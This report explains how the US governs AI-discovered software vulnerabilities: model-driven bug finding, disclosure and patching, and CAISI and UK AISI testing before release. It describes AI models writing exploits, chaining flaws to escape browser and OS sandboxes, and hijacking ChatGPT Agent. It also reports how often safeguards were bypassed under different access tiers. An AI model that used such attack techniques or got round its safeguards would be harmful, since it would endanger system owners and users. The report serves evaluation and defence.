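# Governing AI-discovered software vulnerabilities in the United States: voluntary testing, agency directives and legislation

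## What is an AI-discovered vulnerability, and who has to act on it?

An AI-discovered vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that an AI model found wholly or mainly by itself. The term applies no matter who ran the model, whether its developer, a security firm, a government or a criminal. Most of these flaws are of kinds that people have looked for over decades. In 2026, frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) became able to find them quickly and in large numbers, and sometimes to write code that exploits them.

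Several US federal measures address these flaws and the AI models that find them. AI companies voluntarily let the government test their models. A June 2026 executive order directed agencies to work on both the flaws and the models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, orders civilian agencies to fix flaws in their own systems, and Congress is considering bills that would go further. However, private companies and volunteers produce much of the software at risk, and the mandatory federal rules on fixing flaws mostly do not apply to them.

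### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, contained a mistake for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiving machine reports which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch fell within the expected limits, but it did not check the beginning. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model from the AI company Anthropic, found the missing check and worked out that a report with an impossible starting point could crash a machine running OpenBSD.

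The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability, in this case the malformed report. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and OpenBSD now has one. The flaw was a zero-day because no fix existed when the model found it. Security researchers call a flaw an N-day once a patch is out. An N-day is publicly known but still dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

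Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists several competing meanings of "zero-day". Under one, the flaw became public before the software's maker knew of it; under another, it became public before a fix was available, whatever the maker knew. Counts of zero-days from different organisations may therefore not be comparable. (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long coordinated the reporting of flaws.)

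A vulnerability is also only one step toward a successful attack. The OpenBSD flaw lets an outsider crash a computer, which could bring down a company's network, but crashing a computer is different from taking control of it. Tony Sager, a former NSA official, argues in the Center for Internet Security's *Mythos AI* that attackers face costs and failures too, and that well-configured, well-separated systems will block most realistic attacks even before a patch arrives. He still expects the speed and volume of discovery to strain already overextended defence teams.

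### How a model finds a flaw

Anthropic's researchers placed a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection. They then gave the model a one-paragraph instruction essentially asking it to find a security vulnerability. To save effort, they had the model grade each file before the search, from 1 to 5, by how likely it was to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet would get a 5. Many copies of the model then searched in parallel, starting with the most promising files. They worked on different files so that they would not all find the same bug.

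Each copy of the model read the code, formed a hypothesis about where it might fail, and ran the program to test it, adding diagnostic code or using a debugger where useful. If the hypothesis was wrong, the copy tried again. Each run ended with either a finding that there was no bug or a report containing steps to reproduce the fault and a proof of concept (a working demonstration). Another copy of the model read the report and filtered out bugs that were real but trivial. Human specialists checked reports of the most severe bugs before Anthropic sent them to anyone.

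The test run matters because a language model can convincingly describe a bug that does not exist. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because an automatic tool can confirm them with almost no ambiguity. Their method should be less dependable for flaws that no such tool can confirm as clearly, such as a badly designed rule about who may see which records.

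People remain involved throughout, so "AI-discovered" is a matter of degree. In spring 2026, the security firm Theori reported a serious Linux flaw now known as Copy Fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* credits Taeyang Lee, a Theori researcher who used the firm's AI code-analysis tool, while CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* credits the AI platform. The difference matters little for assigning duties, because only Lee and Theori could decide whom to tell.

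### From discovery to patch

The developer is the company that trained the model and decides who may use it and under what restrictions. The finder is whoever runs the model and learns of the flaw. Anthropic was both in the OpenBSD case. In the Copy Fail case, the finder was a security firm using its own tool. A developer may never hear about the flaws its customers find.

A finder who wants the flaw fixed will normally follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed time. The waiting period, or embargo, is a compromise between publishing immediately, which would reveal the flaw to attackers, and keeping it secret indefinitely, which would leave users unaware of it and remove pressure on the maker to fix it. In July 2026 CISA issued guidance on the practice with the NSA and three foreign partners. *Establishing a Coordinated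 Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because someone else may find the same flaw, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. It leaves the length of the embargo to the maker and the researcher. Anthropic committed to an outer limit of 90 plus 45 days after it reports a flaw.

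The maker has to confirm the report, write a fix and release it. The maker may be a company with a security team or an open-source maintainer, who looks after freely available code and may be an unpaid volunteer. Linux has an extra stage because one group maintains the kernel, the core of the system, and separate organisations package it into the "distributions" that people install. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, the kernel's code had a fix on 1 April, and publication followed on 29 April.

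Reports disagree on whether users could install that fix by then. CyberScoop reported that the major distributions had issued patches before Theori published. Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit* reports that the flaw became public before a fix was ready, which annoyed Linux users. Since the kernel itself had a fix four weeks earlier, the disagreement is probably about the distributions' packages. A contributor to oss-sec, a public mailing list on open-source security, recalled that the security company Qualys had already complained in March 2026 that coordinating with both the kernel team and the distributions was becoming harder.

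On 22 April, a week before publication, Copy Fail received the identifier CVE-2026-31431. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international scheme that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability one number and one record, so that makers, users and governments know they mean the same flaw. Authorised organisations issue the numbers, and makers are often authorised to issue them for their own products. CISA and its partners call these records a prerequisite for the federal government's response to vulnerabilities. They also advise against "silent fixes", where a maker repairs a flaw without mentioning it, because users are much less likely to install an update if they do not know what it is for.

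The operator, the organisation that runs the affected system, must then install the fix. A working exploit for Copy Fail was public within a day of disclosure. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* records that on 1 May CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already used. CyberInsider reported that the listing gave federal civilian agencies until 15 May to fix it, and that CISA urged everyone else to do the same. An agency that took all the time allowed would have been exposed to a public exploit for about two weeks, though Copy Fail was useful only to an attacker who already had some access to the machine.

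Government can also get involved much earlier. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency receives vulnerability reports, analyses them with the software's maker, coordinates the fix, gives affected users time to apply it and then publishes the vulnerability. But a finder may report a vulnerability directly to the maker, as Theori did.

### Governing the model and governing the flaw

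Public policy can address the AI models that can find software flaws, or the flaws they have found. Pre-deployment testing addresses the models by measuring what they can do before their developers release them. The results can inform decisions about who gets access and when. Patching rules address the flaws by setting how soon an operator must install a fix.

Holding back a model leaves existing flaws in place for a person or another model to find, while patching a flaw does not make the model any less capable. Patching rules apply regardless of how a flaw was found. Copy Fail entered the KEV catalog because attackers were using it, and the same deadline would have applied if Lee had found it by hand. A rule that covered only developers of frontier models, however, might not have applied to Theori.

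In practice the two overlap. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by having it look for unknown flaws in real software, so the evaluation itself found flaws that somebody then had to report and fix. Early access gives trusted partner organisations a model before its general release so that they can strengthen their defences. It is an attempt to gain time for patching by controlling who can use the model.

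Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, treats the two in separate sections and divides the work among agencies that had not all dealt with AI before:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and runs the National Vulnerability Database, which builds on CVE records.
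- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the body within NIST that evaluates AI models.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) defends national security systems and also collects foreign intelligence; under the order its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of cyber capability.
- CISA issues patching directives to civilian agencies, keeps the KEV catalog and helps to coordinate disclosure.
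- The Treasury Department leads Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities announced in July 2026.
- The National Cyber Director heads a White House office that Congress created, and advises on both the models and the flaws.

### What each kind of instrument can compel

A voluntary agreement binds only those who join it, and only to its terms. A developer can decline to submit a model for testing without breaking any law. If it takes part, some promises, such as keeping information confidential, may be enforceable as contracts.

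An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It must rest on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives him, and a later President can revoke it. Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to design a framework for testing models, but developers can choose not to take part, and the order expressly states that this part does not authorize compulsory licensing. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a hospital could not sue under it to get faster help with its defences.

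The rules on publishing a policy that tells outsiders how to report a flaw illustrate the difference between guidance and a binding operational directive. CISA and its partners recommend that software makers publish such a policy, but the guidance carries no penalty for those that don't. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires federal civilian agencies to publish one. The Cyber Resilience Act, a European Union law, places the same duty on suppliers.

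CISA's directives get their force from Congress, which defined a binding operational directive in the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* as "a compulsory direction to an agency". Directives do not cover national security systems, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' compliance, can revise or repeal one that departs from its policies. Directives also do not bind companies, although they can affect some companies through contracts. The current patching directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), does not apply to federal contractors, but it requires agencies to review their contracts with those who support or operate their systems, as the law firm Wiley noted in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). CISA (2026) offers the directive's approach to everyone else as a practical tool.

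A statute can bind anyone within the reach of federal power, carry penalties and stay in force until Congress changes it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which already applies to finders, makes it a crime to break into a computer without authorization, with or without an AI model, and well-meaning researchers have faced legal threats. A software maker can reduce that risk by authorizing good-faith testing in its disclosure policy. The federal government still mostly advises private operators on how soon to install a patch, though a contract or an industry regulator may require more.

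## How far has AI changed the finding, fixing and exploiting of flaws?

Frontier models have made it much faster and cheaper to find flaws and write exploits. Repair has sped up far less, especially for software that volunteers maintain. Most of the public evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, and its model Claude Mythos Preview, which found the OpenBSD flaw. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company gave early access to about 50 partners, many of them makers of important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

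Outsiders could check little of what Anthropic claimed that day. Over 99% of the flaws were not yet fully patched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and published hashes of some of their reports. A hash, which is a digital fingerprint of a document, will let anyone confirm later that Anthropic held a particular report in April, but not that the report was correct.

### What the model found and how Anthropic checked it

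A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the crash flaw. The run that found the crash flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major service, cost about $10,000. They found a 16-year-old flaw that had been missed by fuzzing, in which testers feed a program millions of random files and watch for crashes. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit.

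They also claimed, partly by extrapolation, thousands of further flaws of high or critical severity. Human reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports a larger check with less favorable results. It covers 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, confirmed 1,587 of them (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. About three in ten of the real flaws were therefore less serious than the model had estimated.

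### The Firefox figures

Two results about the Firefox browser are easy to confuse, because one measures exploitation and the other measures discovery.

Anthropic tested whether its models could write working exploits for flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had since patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and got partway on 29 more attempts. These figures count attempts, so the model did not necessarily exploit 181 separate flaws.

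The test environment also lacked Firefox's sandbox, which keeps code from a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to get past it. Anthropic had acknowledged that Firefox's layered defences would have been effective against the earlier model's exploits. But Mythos Preview can sometimes get through such layers. Carlini and colleagues describe an exploit for an unnamed web browser in which the model combined four flaws to escape the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system.

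Mozilla reported that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026). Its earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own counts because the software's maker judged the flaws worth fixing and fixed them, though Mozilla was collaborating with Anthropic. The two scans may have differed in effort as well as in model, so the twelvefold difference is a poor measure of how much the model improved.

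A broader internal test gave a similar result for exploitation. Anthropic regularly runs its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and grades the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. However, it could not produce a working exploit for a flaw it found in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart.

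### From candidates to patches

In May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own open-source scans found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher.

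The reliability of these figures depends on the underlying survey. Anthropic compiled the partners' total from 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings differently, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches released so far at just over 9,300, which would cover about 7% of the total if each patch fixed one flaw.

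Anthropic publishes much more detail about its own open-source work. The counts below cover all severities and several Claude models, and come from its dashboard, as updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the definitions come from *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checked it |
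| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings the firms judged real, including duplicates and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after a firm's review and 3,225 without one |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer answered |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws fixed in the project's own code after the report |

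A backlog forms before maintainers hear of the flaws. Outside firms have reviewed only about one candidate in six, and Anthropic says that it and the firms have confirmed many flaws that they lack the capacity to report. A second backlog forms once maintainers receive the reports. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) sent to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, the share of reported flaws known to be patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

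Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, judges the record much more harshly. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. The gap between 217 and 629 may exist partly because the ledger withholds a finding's details until its disclosure period ends. Garrity also takes the more than 1,600 entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. It marks an entry as withdrawn if someone else had already reported the flaw, and Garrity counts only 419 withdrawals for any reason.

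His evidence on maintainers' workload is stronger. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings no human has checked to maintainers who sign up. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the service's 34 published reports on curl as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. This is a small sample from one project, but it shows why the 94% confirmation rate on Anthropic's dashboard cannot predict what a maintainer will receive. That rate covers only findings that security firms reviewed.

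By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks, but that average necessarily excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

Flaws are fixed faster when the organisation that finds them also owns the code. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7 through a security product patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies working on their own software. Anthropic says it has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026).

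### Why more discovery can mean fewer fixes

An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a project's maintainers have 200 hours a month for security work. Checking a report takes them 2 hours, and fixing a real flaw takes 8. They check every report before fixing anything.

| Each month | Reports | Real flaws | Hours checking | Hours left for fixing | Fixed | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
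| Before AI tools | 20 | 10 | 40 | 160 | 10 | 0 |
| Four times as many reports | 80 | 40 | 160 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| The same flaws, with false reports removed first | 40 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 15 | 25 |

When reports quadruple, fixes fall by half because checking uses up most of the maintainers' time. After six months they know of 210 unfixed flaws. Removing false reports in advance triples fixes, which is the argument for having security firms review findings first, but it still leaves 25 flaws a month unfixed. The maintainers could also stop checking once they had enough real flaws to fill their time, but they might leave a report of a serious flaw unread.

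The remaining flaws were in the software before they were discovered, and the danger is that someone else will find them with a similar model. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger suggest that this could happen easily, because its models repeatedly found the same bugs. An outsider using a different model and method might find fewer of them.

### Time from disclosure to exploitation

Releasing a patch can help attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and then attack machines that have not been updated. Anthropic tested how quickly Mythos Preview could do this with flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel that became public in January and February 2026, after the model's training data ended. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), the model produced working exploits in hours instead of weeks. In an earlier test on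 Linux, it combined several flaws to take full control of a machine in under a day, for less than $2,000.

These tests measure how long it takes to write a working exploit. The time until the first real attack also depends on whether anyone wants to use it. With Copy Fail, both the exploit and the first known attacks came within two days of publication. But Garrity tracked 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic and found evidence of attacks on only two. That is reassuring about the published flaws, though his count could not include most of Anthropic's findings, which remain confidential.

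Faster exploits can cancel out the benefit of more patches. Suppose operators take 30 days to install each patch and attackers pursue every one. If writing an exploit takes 14 days, each patch leaves systems exposed for 16 days, so ten patches a month mean 160 days of exposure. If writing an exploit takes one day and the software maker releases 20 patches a month, the total rises to 580 days. Installing patches faster would reduce exposure, and CISA now gives federal agencies only three days for some flaws. None of Anthropic's figures measures installation, and its dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the project has released a fix.

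### Familiar flaws and familiar defences

These developments can also be read less alarmingly. Mozilla said it had not seen any bugs in the Firefox work that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can now find them all. Most of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard describe well-known kinds of memory error, such as a program writing data outside the space reserved for it. Carlini and colleagues concede that the model's exploits also rely on established techniques.

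If the flaws are familiar, familiar defences should apply. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logging because these help even when a patch is late. In later research, it argued that hunting for flaws one at a time scales poorly. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessarily exposed code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, a common tool for remote access, the model found 4,500 lines of experimental code that a stranger could reach even though the feature was off by default. OpenSSH's developers responded with a version that stops people who have not logged in from reaching about 20% of the code. Such a change protects against undiscovered flaws in the closed-off code.

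This reading is probably right about the kinds of flaw, although Anthropic's focus on memory errors biases the evidence. It is weaker on workload, because people still need time to check familiar bugs, fix them and install the fixes, and 271 such bugs in one release take a lot of time. Layered defences also help less against a model that can combine several flaws to get through them.

### How long restricted access can help

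Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start. How long it lasts depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download the models, run them privately and remove their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If that estimate holds, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November 2026, counting from Anthropic's announcement. These dates are rough at best, because the lag across cyber tasks may differ from the lag in writing exploits for real software. Another company could also release an equally capable closed model sooner.

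The head start was short for open-source software. Anthropic's limit on confidentiality was 135 days, so a flaw it reported on announcement day could stay confidential until 20 August. Many reports went out much later, and by 2 November, close to the end of the estimated window, maintainers had patched only about one in eight reported flaws. Companies that could run the model on their own code were better able to use the time.

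Anthropic has widened access. In June 2026 it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, CyberScoop reported. In October it combined Glasswing with a second programme and created three tiers of access. Individual researchers and open-source maintainers can now apply for the lowest tier. The US government helps review applications for the least restricted tier, which covers testing systems such as power grids.

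This arrangement relies on safeguards as well as a list of approved users. ETV Bharat describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, a newer, publicly available model, ten multi-stage attack tasks five times each. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With the lowest tier of access, four of the 50 attempts succeeded, and with the middle tier, 34 did. Anthropic ran the test itself, and a user who disguised an attack as routine work might succeed more often than these attempts did.

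Restriction also does little to prevent discovery by models that are already public. Carlini and colleagues found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6, which was generally available in April, so they mainly held back the ability to find subtler flaws and write exploits. Each new restricted model can give defenders another lead of a few months. But once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, anyone can search for the flaws it found in April that are still unpatched.

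## How does government testing before release work, and what can it detect?

In the United States, CAISI is largely responsible for testing frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with five developers. Its tests can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but they are much weaker evidence that a model lacks one. They also do not identify which flaws in software makers' products the model will find.

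### The agreements

CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created after its 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

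CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the main public source on the terms of the testing agreements. CAISI can test a model before and after release and do other research with the developer. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. A safeguard that makes a model refuse hacking requests would hide how well it can hack, and someone might later get around the safeguard.

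The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. The NSA's classified benchmark for identifying covered frontier models is separate and comes from the June executive order. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

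NIST's announcements do not specify how long a developer must allow for testing, how many evaluations covered hacking, what the results were, or what happens if CAISI finds a danger. NIST describes the purpose as information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding of AI capabilities within government. This suggests that CAISI can warn the developer and other agencies, but that the developer still decides whether to release the model.

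In one published case, from July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's specialists found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought that attackers could not use them. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI cites the work as an example of testing that led to fixes.

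The case is less reassuring about testing before release. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the product, but it attacked a version OpenAI had already released. The flaws it found were also ones the product's maker could patch. If CAISI found that a model was very good at breaking into other people's software, OpenAI could only restrict the model, add safeguards or delay its release.

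CAISI has limited resources for testing. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. Private testers could take on some of the work, but Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

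CAISI has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI. It has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move there because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor.

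Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think the move could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be right, but the critics' concern is harder to assess while CAISI publishes nothing, because outsiders cannot compare what its testers found with what the government did about it. In late 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI still lists both evaluations on its blog.

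### A cyber evaluation, step by step

Two evaluations that CAISI published in 2026 show its method in some detail. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and Kimi K3, jointly with AISI, in July. Both are open-weight models from Chinese companies, and CAISI's duties include assessing foreign competitors' AI systems. It also tested American models for comparison.

Testers first choose tasks. For DeepSeek, CAISI (2026) used 285 difficult "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a small program or server to recover a hidden piece of text. These are convenient because a computer can check the answer. CAISI committed to its full set of benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. DeepSeek's model was about level with American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but it performed like one released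 eight months earlier on CAISI's set, which included tests that are not public.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two harder tasks used to test the model. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, the model is given 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and tries to write an exploit for each. The other task is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

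A language model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to an agent, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. For DeepSeek and its rivals, CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, AISI's free testing toolkit. CAISI also limited the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that a model could read and write. The limit was one million tokens (weighted by type) for the hacking challenges and 100 million for The Last Ones. To check that it had set DeepSeek's model up properly, CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores. In the Kimi evaluation, the testers turned off the American models' safeguards.

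The testers then run the task repeatedly, because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

Scoring gives credit for partial progress. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In ExploitBench, the levels range from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but never reached the top level, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An overall score can therefore hide whether a model produced an exploit that takes control, which matters most to a defender.

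To combine results from many tests, CAISI borrows a method from exam marking called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. It estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures, assuming that the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where p is the probability of success, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The ratio between two models' odds therefore depends only on the gap in their abilities and is the same for every task. CAISI sets the scale so that a model's odds of success increase tenfold with each 400-point increase in ability.

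GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time. However, these ratings also cover software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. On the hacking challenges alone, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek's model an estimated 32%.

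Finally, the testers report the result with its margin of error and caveats. The Kimi K3 assessment concluded that the model could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. It also noted that The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers built in. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits.

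The timing was also useful. CAISI and AISI published on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI made its Kimi K3 model available and four days before the company planned to release the weights. Once anyone can download the weights, a warning can only help defenders prepare.

### What the British tests found

AISI publishes much more than CAISI about the leading American models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in only two of ten attempts, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it had a slightly higher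 pass rate than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level individual tasks (71.4% against 68.6%).

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately plant a route for an attacker. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

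Each result comes from a small number of attempts, so the table also gives a 95% Wilson interval, the range of underlying success rates consistent with that result.

| Model | Simulated network | Runs finished | Success rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
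| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The improvement from three successes to six could be luck, and so could the difference between Mythos Preview's April result and GPT-5.5's. The Zero Energy results are too lopsided to be luck.

These percentages don't measure the chance that an attack on a real company would succeed. In one respect they understate the danger, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. But a clumsy attempt on a real network can alert its defenders, which may make later attempts harder.

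Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways it was easier or simpler than a real target. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and a mistake in the network's settings let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today.

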